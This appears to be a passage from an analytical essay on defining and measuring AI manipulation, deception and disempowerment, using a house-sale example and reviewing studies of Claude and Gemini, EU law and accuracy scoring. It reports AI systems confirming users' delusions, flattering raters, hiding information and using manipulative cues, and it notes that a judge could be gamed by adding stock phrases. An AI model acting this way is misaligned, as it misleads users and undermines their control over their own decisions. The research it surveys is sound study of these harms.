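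The designer could treat only Ana's wishes as delicate, so that the adviser may aim at her beliefs. But then the adviser could again earn his commission by lying, because Ana may sell if she believes the lie about the motorway, even if what she ultimately wants hasn't changed. To prevent this, the designer would have to reward accurate beliefs about whatever matters to her, which brings back Armstrong's problem of measuring understanding. Treating her wishes as delicate would also remove the adviser's reason to help her discover that she would rather live near her daughter.

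How serious the objection is depends on what the system is for. A system that sells train tickets can be indifferent to passengers' political beliefs. Ana's adviser could also be useful while remaining indifferent. If she decided on her own to sell, he could find her a buyer and get her a good price, since the buyer and the price are robust. Bengio and colleagues propose a predictor that is never rewarded in training for the effects of its answers, and it is meant to answer questions honestly without this kind of teaching. How much is lost depends on whether people can learn what they need by questioning such a system or need one that identifies what they have failed to ask.

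### Verdicts on the house sale

Comparing the accounts on Ana's case requires a few more details. The adviser earns a commission whenever she sells. When he selects his facts, he knows he is leaving out reasons that matter to her. The good explanation comes in two forms. In one, the adviser wants to help Ana decide and would have explained just as well if it had made her stay. In the other, he says the same words, but only because he expects them to earn him the commission.

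| Test of manipulation | Lie | Selective account | Good explanation, to help her | Same explanation, for the commission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incentive to change her beliefs | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Intent to bring about the sale | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Covertness about something she would want to know | Yes | Yes | No | Only if he hides the commission |
| Harm, with the utilities above | Yes | Yes | No | No |
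| Trickery, by the adviser's own standards | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Carelessness about showing her reasons | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

Path-specific training isn't in the table because it doesn't classify conversations. It removes an incentive before the conversation starts, and it does so in the same way for all four columns.

In the last column, tests that look at the adviser's motive give a different result from tests that look at what Ana receives. She hears a complete and fair account in both of the last two columns. Calling the last case manipulation seems harsh, but the adviser's motive is a reason to watch him, because he may stop telling the full truth when it no longer helps him sell the house. A designer who has to choose a system before it gives any advice may therefore care more about motive than a court judging a single sale.

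Trickery by the adviser's own standards does best overall. It separates the lie and the selective account from both good explanations, and it needs no ranking of Ana's options. But it counts the selective account as trickery only if the adviser knew the missing reasons mattered to her. Suppose he left out her garden because he sincerely thought nobody stays in a house for a garden. He tricked no one by his own standards. Whether he left out something that mattered depends on how much the garden matters to Ana.

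## Judging by each person's own values

Ana knows how much her garden matters to her, even if her adviser doesn't. A designer could therefore use each person's own values as the standard for that person, without writing a theory of what is good for everybody. A judge would read each conversation and decide whether it had led the person away from the truth or from what they care about. Human judges could only read a small sample of conversations, but language models can now read millions.

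This approach leaves the ranking of outcomes to the person concerned. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, tried it on conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic, and the other two also helped to write *Gradual Disempowerment*. They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that:

- the person has inaccurate beliefs about reality;
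- the person's value judgments are untrue to their own values;
- the person's actions, or actions that others take for them, don't fit those values.

Their example is someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An AI assistant might convince him that the forest is scrubland, which would make his beliefs inaccurate. It might pressure him, without his noticing, to rank jobs above wildlife when he really cares more about wildlife. Or he might keep his beliefs and values but ask the assistant to write his letter to the council, and the letter might not express his view.

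Sharma and colleagues use "values" to mean lasting principles that guide a person across many situations, not passing preferences. They think people have to discover their values for themselves. An assistant that replaces a user's moral judgment with its own may therefore disempower the user even if its judgment is better. Their definition of situational disempowerment concerns a given situation, not how much power or skill someone has, so a prisoner who understands his position and acts on his values is not situationally disempowered.

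All three versions of Ana's case now get a plausible verdict. The lie gives her a false belief. The selective account may leave each of her beliefs accurate, but she then sells a home that her own values gave her reasons to keep. The good explanation doesn't give her a false belief or lead her to act against her values, provided the wish to live near her daughter is really hers. The judge doesn't need a view on how much a garden or living near a daughter matters, but does need to know Ana's view, which she may never have mentioned to the adviser.

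### Potential and delegation

Sharma and colleagues had the same difficulty, because transcripts seldom reveal what users value. They therefore mostly measured a conversation's potential to disempower someone, which they call "disempowerment potential". They compare this to a visit to the doctor, who controls which drugs a patient can get and much of what the patient understands about his own health. That control creates the potential for disempowerment, but actual disempowerment depends on whether the doctor does what the patient would consider best for himself.

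They rated each conversation on a four-level scale. Besides "none", the levels are roughly as follows:

| Kind of potential | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | The AI lets a minor factual error pass | The AI supports a questionable belief or gives biased information | The AI confirms a delusion or makes up information |
| Distorted value judgments | The user sometimes asks for the AI's opinion on values | The user regularly asks the AI what is right or wrong | The user systematically leaves moral judgment to the AI |
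| Distorted actions | The user asks for advice but decides for himself | The user regularly delegates significant decisions | The user delegates many decisions in several areas of life |

The first row mainly compares what the AI writes with the facts. The other two largely measure how much the user delegates. If Ana asked an excellent adviser to decide for her about the sale, the pension and the move, the conversation would be rated high for distorted actions. A good doctor with trusting patients would also score high. The rating would be low if Ana asked a bad adviser one question and then made her own decision based on his bad advice.

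The measure is still useful because heavy delegation shows where a bad adviser could do the most damage, just as a factory inspector reports an unguarded saw before anyone has lost a finger. But Sharma and colleagues say explicitly that deferring to someone is not in itself disempowering, so a count of conversations with potential for disempowerment covers only opportunities for harm.

### A week of conversations with Claude

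The main sample was 1,499,397 consumer conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed those with little bearing on the question, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the remaining 110,233.

The first step also removed conversations in which users showed malicious intent, because Sharma and colleagues think an AI system should not empower people to do harm. They also think immediate safety should come before empowerment when a user is in an acute crisis. Both choices seem right, but they mean a person's own values set the standard only within limits that someone else has chosen.

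Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe potential for distorted value judgments and for distorted actions was rarer, but each appeared in more than one conversation in 10,000. For a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, the first rate would mean about 76,000 a day. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion, as did about 5% of those on health. The figure was below 1% for software development, which made up about 40% of all conversations.

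In these conversations, Claude agreed too readily more often than it invented facts, which it rarely did. Some users believed that relatives or secret services were persecuting them, and Claude answered with words such as "CONFIRMED". In other conversations it called users' partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told the users to leave. It also wrote series of romantic messages and told users how many hours to wait before sending each one. Most users in these groups had asked for the verdict or the messages, and few pushed back.

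Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that disempowerment had actually happened, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message that Claude had drafted. They found such signs for beliefs in 0.048% of conversations (about 720) and for actions in 0.018% (about 270), but none for value judgments. One group of users had sent Claude's messages to partners or relatives and then wrote things like "it wasn't me".

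Those users come closest to the ideal of judging people by their own values, because they made the judgment themselves. Sharma and colleagues think the true rates are probably higher, since someone who regrets following advice may never come back to tell the chatbot. Most users who had adopted false beliefs expressed no regret. Counting regret can also overstate the rates, because people can regret actions that fit their values. A man who loses his girlfriend after sending an honest message may wish he had never sent it, even if it fully expressed his values.

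### How good is the judge?

To test the larger model, a human labeller rated 50 English conversations on seven scales. Three measured kinds of disempowerment potential, and four measured conditions that might make disempowerment more likely, such as emotional attachment to the AI. The model matched the labeller on 74% of the 350 ratings and came within one level on 96%. The 96% figure is less impressive than it sounds, because on a four-level scale a judge that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every rating except "severe".

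Rare events are also hard to count with an imperfect judge. The 0.076% is about 1,140 conversations, roughly 1% of those the larger model rated. If that model wrongly rated 1% of harmless conversations as severe, its mistakes alone could produce that figure, and a test on 50 conversations can't rule out such an error rate. The summaries of what happened make it unlikely that every case is a mistake, but the same model helped produce them. In a separate test, the first filter made the opposite error, removing about 12% of conversations with moderate or severe potential. Sharma and colleagues therefore present their results as a broad picture rather than precise estimates.

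Even perfect agreement with the labeller would show only that the model can apply the scale, not that the scale tracks people's values, because the labeller also had only the transcripts to judge those values from. A better test would be to interview users some weeks after their conversations and compare their answers with the ratings. Sharma and colleagues recommend interviews, along with studies that follow people across many conversations.

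### What users approve of

A simpler idea is to ask users whether they liked the conversation. Sharma and colleagues analysed more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that Claude's users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential of any of the three kinds got a larger share of thumbs up than average. So did conversations in which users had apparently adopted false beliefs. Approval was well below average only where users had apparently made value judgments or taken actions untrue to their values. This lower approval is partly built into the measure, since regret is one of the signs the judge uses to identify such cases.

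The results have two possible explanations. Users may enjoy being misled and flattered, in which case their approval is a bad guide to their deeper values. Or many may just have wanted help with a difficult message and got it, so the potential never turned into harm. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that people may have a lasting wish to defer. Choosing between the explanations would require information about users' values that the study lacked.

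The answer matters for training, because companies often use a "preference model", which predicts which responses people will prefer, to reward the AI system they are training. Sharma and colleagues tested one on 360 artificial prompts designed to draw disempowering answers from an AI. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 responses to each prompt, and the researchers used the preference model to select the highest-rated response from increasingly large sets of them. The share of selected responses that were disempowering hardly changed as the sets grew, so this preference model neither encouraged nor discouraged such responses much.

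The judge in this test sometimes classified two responses with identical advice differently because only one of them added a phrase such as "but you know best". A system that learned from this judge could learn to add the phrase and change nothing else. Ana's adviser could similarly tell her about the roof and the taxes, leave out the garden, and then assure her that the decision is entirely hers.

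### Manipulative cues and changed minds

An experiment can count a system's manipulative methods and separately measure what people do afterwards, instead of inferring their values from transcripts. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) took this approach in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, which tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro in nine experiments with 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India.

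Some participants rated a public policy. Others divided an imaginary sum between a safe and a risky investment fund, or said which of two invented food supplements they preferred. The researchers assigned each participant at random to one of three groups:

- The first group read cards with arguments and had no contact with an AI.
- The second group talked with Gemini, which had a hidden goal but no instruction to manipulate. Its instructions told it not to invent misinformation or deceive anyone.
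- The third group talked with Gemini after the researchers had told it to pursue a hidden goal by using specific manipulative cues.

Participants then gave their opinion again and had a chance to act on it, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus payment.

| Topic | Effect on beliefs, compared with cards | Effect on actions, compared with cards | Did the instruction to manipulate add anything? |
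|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | More people changed or strengthened their beliefs in both AI groups | More people signed petitions, with no significant difference in donations | No significant difference |
| Investment | More people changed or strengthened their beliefs in both AI groups | More people invested bonus money, with no significant difference in requests for a financial adviser | Only for strengthening beliefs |
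| Health | More people changed sides if Gemini had the instruction; fewer strengthened their beliefs if it didn't | No significant difference | Yes, for changing sides |

In the conversations on public policy, a language model also counted eight kinds of cue, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and false urgency. At least one appeared in 30.3% of Gemini's responses when it was told to manipulate, and in 8.8% when it wasn't. The instruction didn't significantly increase Gemini's effect on what people believed or did.

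People changed their minds less often in conversations where Gemini appealed to fear or guilt, and more often where it disparaged other groups of people or made participants doubt their surroundings. These correlations are weaker evidence than the comparison between groups, because Akbulut and colleagues did not correct for the number of comparisons they made, and because Gemini may have appealed to guilt mainly when people were already resisting.

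Akbulut and colleagues treat manipulation as always causing process harm, because it disrespects a person's ability to reason. It causes outcome harm only if it succeeds and the change is bad for that person. Their results show that one kind of harm can't be used to measure the other. In the policy conversations, the instructed version of Gemini would be much more manipulative than the other version under a definition based on process, but about as manipulative under one based on changed minds. Training a model to stop using the eight cues might make it more respectful without making it less influential.

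Participants could also change their minds without suffering outcome harm. Gemini argued for the safe fund with some participants and for the risky one with others, so some may have ended up with a better plan than they started with. The researchers could not ethically do anyone serious harm. They call their measure "persuasive efficacy" because it doesn't distinguish manipulation from good arguments. To identify the harmful changes, they would have needed information about each participant's interests.

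The measured effect depends heavily on the baseline. The cards also presented one side more favourably than the other, so the comparison group received something close to Ana's selective account. An adviser who misled people as much as the cards did would appear to have no effect. Comparing Gemini with balanced cards could therefore give different results, and a regulator can't determine from experiments alone which comparison to use.

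Results from one country also don't apply to every country. Results in India differed significantly from those in the United Kingdom or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. Participants in India were more likely to commit to an action on health and public policy, but fewer of them strengthened their beliefs.

### Significant harm and severe risk

The European Union's ban on manipulation by AI considers both process and outcome. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (Franklin, Moreira Tomei and Gorman, 2023) quotes the version that the European Parliament adopted in June 2023. It covers AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with the aim or effect of distorting someone's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The person must take a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and this must cause, or be likely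 to cause, significant harm to somebody. Akbulut and colleagues point out that Article 5 of the final Act kept the condition of significant harm.

If Ana's adviser were an AI system and lied to her about the motorway, he would probably meet all the conditions except the last. It is harder to say whether he did her significant harm. She received a fair price, so a court that looked only at her bank account would find no loss. The court would have to ask what the house meant to her and, because the harm must be "significant", how much worse off she was. The causal definition of harm doesn't require that second question to be answered to establish whether harm occurred.

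The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 help with this. They count physical, psychological, financial and economic harm, and they judge whether harm is significant by factors such as its severity, how long it lasts, how many people it affects and how vulnerable those people are. Judges are used to weighing such factors case by case, but they must still decide how bad it is for someone like Ana to lose a home that she wanted to keep.

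Franklin and colleagues see a gap in the draft's focus on behaviour. An AI system might change what people like today and affect what they do only years later, when nobody would connect the two. They want the ban to cover distorted preferences as well. This would close the gap but also bring in the hardest cases, because a court can often establish what someone did but would find it much harder to establish what they would otherwise have come to want. Franklin and colleagues also propose to define an informed decision partly by the absence of manipulation. That part of the definition would be circular, since the law describes manipulation partly by its effect on informed decisions.

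AI companies set thresholds for a model's capabilities, which they can test before releasing it. Google DeepMind (2025) added one for harmful manipulation to its safety framework in September 2025. It covers models that people could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes contexts (quoted in Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025). Google DeepMind (2026) called the threshold "exploratory" when describing the experiments with Gemini. Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from April 2026, still lists harmful manipulation under misuse, next to cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction.

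Article 5 and DeepMind's threshold would apply very differently to Ana's adviser. A single sale could violate Article 5 if the harm was significant enough, but it would be little evidence that a model had crossed a threshold meant for severe risks. A model could also cross that threshold before it had harmed anyone. But a model that persuaded millions of people to stop smoking would also change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially. The words "manipulative" and "misused" in the threshold separate this from manipulation, and somebody has to decide whether they apply. "Misused" also doesn't fit the conversations in which Claude confirmed people's delusions, because nobody was using Claude to manipulate them.

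### Which of Bob's values?

All these tests need a standard for what is good or bad for a person, and an AI system can change that standard as well as the person's actions. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Months later, she asks it to order fast food. Her two requests conflict, and if the assistant spent those months soothing her worries about her health, it helped produce the second.

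To study such cases, they use a model in which a person moves between mental states. Each state has its own reward function, a formula for how good the person in that state considers the AI's actions. Those actions can also change which state the person is in. A designer therefore has to choose which state's reward function to use before calculating which action is best.

Their simplest case is Bob, whom an AI system can expose to conspiracy theories. In his natural state he hates this and values each exposure at −100. It turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who values each further exposure at 100. If the system leaves him alone, he returns to his natural state. Let leaving him alone be worth 0, and suppose the system makes three choices:

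| Whose values count | Exposing Bob three times | Never exposing him | Better choice by this standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob's values at the start | −100 − 100 − 100 = −300 | 0 | Leave him alone |
| Bob's values at each moment | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | 0 | Expose him |
| Bob's values at the end | 100 + 100 + 100 = 300 | 0 | Expose him |

Bob's initial values can be a bad standard, though most people will say they should count because the system produced his later ones. If he is already a conspiracy theorist when the system starts, a system that serves his initial values will keep him one. If he somehow recovers and asks it to stop, it will lead him back into the conspiracy theories, because it still serves the values he started with.

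Serving someone's earlier values can also change those values. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet. An AI assistant could motivate him to become one, but he would then hate the life. If the assistant serves his initial ambition, it will still make him a poet and keep encouraging him to remain one, however miserable he is.

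We can't tell from the numbers in the table whether an influence is good. Suppose Bob is a lonely man who dreads meeting people, and the system encourages him to join a choir. He hates the first evening and loves the later ones. The calculation is the same, but now his later values seem the better guide. Carroll and colleagues make the same point about changing the story, and conclude that the right standard may sometimes be impossible to identify from the formal structure alone. Nor does the change in Ana's wishes show whether she discovered something about herself or the adviser talked her into it.

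Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of choosing whose values count. One uses the values a person would have had without the AI. Like path-specific training, this gives up the chance for an AI to help someone reach better values. Another allows influence only if the person, in every state they could end up in, would consider the result at least as good as having no AI. In Bob's case, only leaving him alone passes this test, and the lonely man would never get to the choir. They conclude that each of the eight either encourages influence that people wouldn't want or makes the system too cautious.

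Making the system look less far ahead doesn't reliably solve the problem either. A system that considers only its next step has no reason to spend months changing Bob, but it may offer him clickbait, which attracts him now and destroys his trust later. A system that looks further ahead would have a reason to avoid clickbait, but it would also have more opportunities to change what he wants.

Existing training methods already favour some of Bob's selves over others. Carroll and colleagues argue that systems that recommend videos or articles tend to serve people's values at each moment, because they count clicks as they happen. Training chatbots on people's ratings of finished answers is closer to serving their values at the end. A chatbot trained this way can raise its score by flattering its raters or hiding information from them, which may help explain why users gave a thumbs up to so many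 conversations that Sharma and colleagues' judge flagged.

Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic. People help friends and children whose values are changing, usually in ways everyone finds acceptable, without having solved this problem, and AI systems may be able to do the same. But others can more easily notice and correct a parent who influences one child than a system that influences millions of people in the same direction.

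### Values on reflection

One could try to avoid choosing between Ana's earlier and later selves by asking what she would conclude with unlimited time and good conditions for thinking. By this test, an adviser counsels her if he moves her towards that conclusion and manipulates her if he moves her away from it. The selective account counts as manipulation if she would have remembered the garden after thinking long enough.

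Byrnes considers this proposal in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* and thinks it worth pursuing, but he has several doubts. Such reflection may not have a definite result, and people may not be happy with the result if it does. Someone who thought for an unlimited time might go mad, and not everybody would necessarily arrive at true beliefs. A system that pursued what people would eventually want might refuse to do what they want now, including letting them correct it. He also doesn't know how to train a system to have such an abstract aim.

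He suggests that this may be closer to having an AI system learn human values in full than to defining manipulation. If so, the reflective standard loses the appeal of judging by people's own values. The judge would need a far more complete model of Ana to know what she would think after a thousand years of reflection than to find out whether she likes her garden.

Asking Ana whether she approves is much easier, but her answer depends on when one asks. Byrnes notes that a brainwashed person would by definition be very happy afterwards to have been brainwashed, so the judgment should ideally come beforehand. This works well for some influences. Alice could agree in January, for example, to let her assistant nag her about vegetables until June. It works less well when a conversation leads to a discovery. The adviser can't ask Ana in the morning whether she approves of a conversation that may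 leave her wanting to live near her daughter without mentioning her daughter, and that may be enough to start the change.

### Norms that move slowly

Judges have the same problem as the people they judge, because they must learn from human opinions about which influences are acceptable. Byrnes considers having an AI system learn these opinions and act only in ways people would call good. But his worry about slowly shifting norms applies here too, because the system could help shift the opinions meant to restrain it.

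Suppose a scale from 0 to 10 measures how many decisions people leave to AI systems. People start at 0, and each year they approve of going at most one step beyond what they are used to. If a system proposes one step a year, people approve every step and reach 10 after ten years, although at the start they would have rejected anything beyond the first step. A judge that learns from current opinion would also approve every step, even if it was always right about what people thought at the time.

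A judge that kept the opinions of the first year would object in the second. But it would object just as firmly if people had good reasons to change their minds, for example because the systems had become more reliable. A judge that kept the opinions of 1900 would have resisted many changes that most people now consider progress, such as votes for women.

A company could keep several judges, each trained on opinions from a different year, and investigate whenever they disagreed. This would reveal a slow shift in opinions without requiring the company to decide in advance which year was right. But the judges would disagree in the same way whether people had learned from experience or AI systems had worn down their resistance, so the investigators would have to find out how opinions had changed and decide whether that way of changing them was acceptable.

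## Measuring damage to beliefs

Epistemic harm looks like the easiest of the three harms to define. Opinions about acceptable influence may change from year to year, but they have no bearing on whether the city is planning a motorway past Ana's door. A designer could compare people's beliefs with the facts and count it as damage whenever an AI system made those beliefs less accurate. This wouldn't require knowing what anyone wants, or which of a person's past and future selves should count.

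### Deception in a causal game

The most careful definition of this kind covers deception, which Akbulut and colleagues treat as the special case of manipulation that deliberately causes false beliefs. Francis Rhys Ward and co-authors developed it in *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (2023) for causal games, which are causal models in which several agents make decisions and receive payoffs. As Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule (2026), in *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI*, restate it, an agent S deceives an agent T about a proposition if:

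- S intentionally causes T's decision;
- T believes the proposition, and it is false;
- S does not believe it.

Belief and intent are defined here by behaviour, so applying the definitions doesn't require looking inside an AI system. T believes a proposition if T acts as though it had observed the proposition to be true, and would have acted differently had it observed the proposition to be false. S intends an outcome if S would have accepted a different policy had the outcome been guaranteed anyway.

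*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) applies this to a small war game. A defender is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and only the defender knows which. The defender holds its ground or retreats, and an opponent sees this and decides whether to attack, which benefits the opponent only if the defender is weak. The defender gets 2 points for avoiding an attack and 1 point for the action that suits its type, so its best policy is to hold its ground whether it is strong or weak. A weak defender that does this deceives the opponent, because the opponent acts as it would if it had seen that the defender was strong, the defender knows it is weak, and the defender would have retreated if it had been safe from attack either way.

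Ana's adviser meets all three conditions when he lies about the motorway. To establish this, a designer must know the city's plans and how Ana and the adviser would have acted in other circumstances, but doesn't have to rank any outcomes. The definition also covers deception with true statements, which matters in practice. Starace and colleagues report that a game character built to deceive used misdirection rather than fabrication in 95.8% of cases, so a fact-checker would have found few false statements.

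The selective account is harder, because the designer has to name the proposition that Ana wrongly believes. Her beliefs about the roof and the taxes are true. She may wrongly believe that there is no important reason to stay, but which reasons are important depends on what she cares about. The definition of belief also depends on her preferences. If the make of her boiler makes no difference to whether she sells, we can't infer from her choice what she believes about it. The definition therefore covers only beliefs that affect what she does.

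It also leaves out honest mistakes. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) points out that a language model may repeat a common misconception because its training data are full of it, which is different from choosing a false statement because it will mislead. The distinction helps engineers who want to know why a model said something. But a false belief about a motorway is equally bad for Ana in both cases, so a designer who wants to protect beliefs also needs a measure of damage that doesn't depend on motive.

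Inferring beliefs from choices is also crude. An opponent in the war game who knows that the defender always holds its ground learns nothing from seeing it do so. The opponent still believes the defender is strong with probability 0.9, which is exactly right, and attacks nobody. A finer measure would use the opponent's probabilities directly.

### Accuracy scores

*An objection of varying importance to epistemic utility theory* (Levinstein, 2018) sets out the Brier score, the usual measure of how inaccurate a person's beliefs are. A true proposition has the value 1 and a false one the value 0. The score is the sum of the squared differences between these values and the probabilities the person assigns, so a lower score means more accurate beliefs. Dividing the score by the number of propositions gives the mean squared error.

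Now suppose Ana assigns probability 0.6 to each of ten true propositions about her house. Nine concern trivial matters, such as the make of the boiler and the age of the fence. The tenth is that the roof will last another twenty years, and she will sell if she thinks this is less likely than not. Her adviser gives her a lot of correct information about the nine but misleads her about the roof.

| | Before the conversation | After the conversation |
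|---|---|---|
| Nine trivial propositions | 0.6 each, squared error 0.16 | 0.9 each, squared error 0.01 |
| The roof will last | 0.6, squared error 0.16 | 0.2, squared error 0.64 |
| Mean squared error | 0.16 | 0.073 |
| What Ana does | Keeps the house | Sells |

By this measure the adviser has more than halved her error, and she sells a home she had good reason to keep.

The obvious repair is to give each proposition a weight for its importance, as Levinstein describes:

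weighted error = sum of importance × (probability − truth value)²

The weights needn't be exact. With nine trivial propositions, the adviser counts as having damaged Ana's beliefs once the proposition about the roof has about 2.8 times the weight of each of the others. Someone who knows very little about Ana could safely say that it matters that much more. But the adviser decides how much trivia to supply, and if he taught her a thousand facts about the house instead of nine, the roof proposition would need more than 312 times the weight of each. A designer can prevent this by giving trivia no weight, but then he has to define what counts as trivial.

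One could avoid weights by forbidding the adviser to move Ana away from the truth on any proposition. This rule would catch the lie and the claim about the roof without requiring us to know her interests. But almost every long explanation leaves the listener with some new misunderstanding, so even a good adviser would often break the rule. The rule might also miss the selective account, which can work entirely by directing her attention.

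Levinstein's deeper objection to fixed weights is that the importance of a fact often depends on what else is true. Lyndon Johnson's life deserves a five-volume biography because he became president. If he had lost his second Senate race, most of the facts in it would hardly be worth knowing. Once weights depend on other facts, the standard scores stop being "proper", meaning that people no longer expect the best score from holding the probabilities they consider right.

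This would matter to anyone who used such a score to train an AI system. Say there is an even chance that the city will build a motorway. Ana's street has an 80% chance of becoming noisier if it does and a 20% chance if it doesn't, or 50% overall. Noise matters three times as much to her if there is a motorway, because it would go on all night. The expected weighted error is then lowest if she thinks noise is 65% likely, so a system rewarded for reducing that error would exaggerate the risk of noise.

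Even the choice of squared error may depend on interests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* discusses attempts to derive a score from principles about accuracy alone. One principle, from the philosopher James Joyce, is that if a change in someone's degrees of belief doesn't improve accuracy, a further change of the same size in the same direction shouldn't either. But this still leaves several possible scores, including absolute error, which doesn't square the differences.

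Levinstein, in *A Pragmatist’s Guide to Epistemic Utility*, instead connects scores with decisions, using a theorem by the statistician Mark Schervish. A decision to act on a proposition has a threshold t, the probability above which acting is worthwhile. Let w(t) be the weight of decisions with that threshold in a person's life. Someone who assigns probability x to the proposition then receives these penalties:

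if it is true: ∫ from x to 1 of (1 − t) · w(t) dt

if it is false: ∫ from 0 to x of t · w(t) dt

If w(t) is 1 everywhere, the penalties are (1 − x)²/2 and x²/2, which is half the squared error. Squared error therefore suits someone who is equally likely to face any threshold. Ana faces one decision about the roof, with a threshold of 0.5, and none about the fence. A score built from those decisions would rate the adviser as harmful, but building it requires knowing which decisions she faces.

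Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, used an accuracy measure on a case much like hers, in which one AI model acted as a seller trying to get another to view a house with five listed features. Their measure, "belief misalignment", is the change in the buyer's total absolute error over those features, divided by the number of things the seller says. Across this and three other tasks, it correlated more closely with human ratings of deception (0.79) than a count of false statements did (0.61). In the house task, a small model trained to keep misalignment low scored 0.11 on the measure, compared with 0.49 for a similar model with ordinary training. It also did somewhat worse at the task itself, scoring 0.40 rather than 0.53.

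These results are a good reason to measure what listeners believe instead of checking sentences one by one. The measure avoids the problem of trivia because the researchers chose five features that buyers care about. If it used Ana's ten propositions instead, her total error would fall from 4 to 1.7, and the adviser would pass as informative.

Absolute error has another defect, which Levinstein illustrates with an urn. It holds a red, a green and a blue ball, and someone draws one at random. A person who gives each colour a probability of one third has a total absolute error of 4/3, while someone who gives all three a probability of zero has an error of only 1, despite being certain of something impossible. A system unsure of the facts could therefore lower its expected penalty by making listeners overconfident. This is less of a problem in the seller's case, because the seller knows the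 features of the house.

### A prosecutor who never lies

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a case that tests whether accurate beliefs are enough. A judge thinks a defendant is guilty with probability 0.3, and convicts if the probability reaches 0.5. A prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. He can choose any investigation, but he must tell the judge how it works and report the result truthfully.

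Without an investigation, the judge acquits everyone. If an investigation revealed the whole truth, she would convict the 30% of defendants who are guilty. The prosecutor can get more convictions by designing an investigation that always incriminates the guilty and also incriminates three in seven innocent people. It incriminates 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 60% of defendants. Half of them are guilty, so an incriminating result raises the judge's probability of guilt to exactly 0.5 and she convicts. In the other 40% of cases, she knows that the defendant is innocent.

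| Of 100 defendants | No investigation | Prosecutor's investigation | Full truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convicted | 0 | 60 | 30 |
| Guilty but acquitted | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Innocent but convicted | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| Correct verdicts | 70 | 70 | 100 |
| Judge's mean squared error | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0 |

The prosecutor has made the judge's beliefs more accurate, reducing her squared error from 0.21 to 0.15. Her verdicts are right 70% of the time with or without his investigation. She knows how he designed it, and her probabilities are correct given what she has seen. Yet he has raised the conviction rate from zero to twice the rate of guilt.

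The thirty innocent people who go to prison are certainly harmed, but not in their beliefs. Whether the judge is harmed depends on the baseline. She knows more than she would have without an investigation and makes the same number of mistakes, but she would have reached thirty more correct verdicts if she had known the full truth. Using the full truth as the baseline amounts to saying that the prosecutor had a duty to tell her everything he could have found out, much as raising Ana's default utility gave her adviser a duty to inform her.

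The definition of deception from causal games disagrees with the accuracy score in this case. When the judge convicts an innocent person, she acts as she would if she had observed guilt. The prosecutor wanted that decision, and he doesn't count as believing the defendant is guilty, because his behavior doesn't depend on whether the defendant is. All three conditions of the definition hold, so he deceives her in thirty cases out of a hundred. It seems odd to call the judge deceived when she would tell anyone who asked that the chance of guilt was one half.

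The accuracy score gives the more natural assessment of the judge's beliefs, but it doesn't measure her control over the outcome. How much control the prosecutor can take depends on what she values. If she were more reluctant to jail the innocent and required a 0.9 probability of guilt, his best investigation would convict only a third of defendants, and one in ten of those would be innocent.

The judge in *Bayesian Persuasion* avoids false beliefs because the paper assumes she knows what kind of investigation she is looking at. Most people who use a chatbot don't have such knowledge. According to *Truth and Deception* (2026), a predictable bias can't deceive a rational listener, but a literally true message can deceive someone who expects bias and corrects for it. If Ana assumes that every adviser doubles the cost of repairs, an honest figure will leave her expecting half the true cost.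 To predict the damage, a designer needs a model of how the listener interprets what she hears, which is hard to build but concerns her psychology rather than her values.

### Persuading people with facts

Real conversations mix true and false claims. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments that preceded the contest with elite debaters described earlier. In them, 76,977 British adults each talked with one of 19 AI models about one of 707 political issues. The models tried to move them towards a given position by methods such as storytelling, moral appeals, or facts and evidence.

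Models were most persuasive when told to concentrate on facts and evidence. They then shifted opinion by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 when told only to be as persuasive as they could. The same instruction also made the most persuasive models less accurate. A version of GPT-4o from March 2025 made accurate claims 62% of the time with this instruction and 78% with others. For the combination of model, training and instructions that the researchers estimated to be the most persuasive, 29.7% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16.0% on average.

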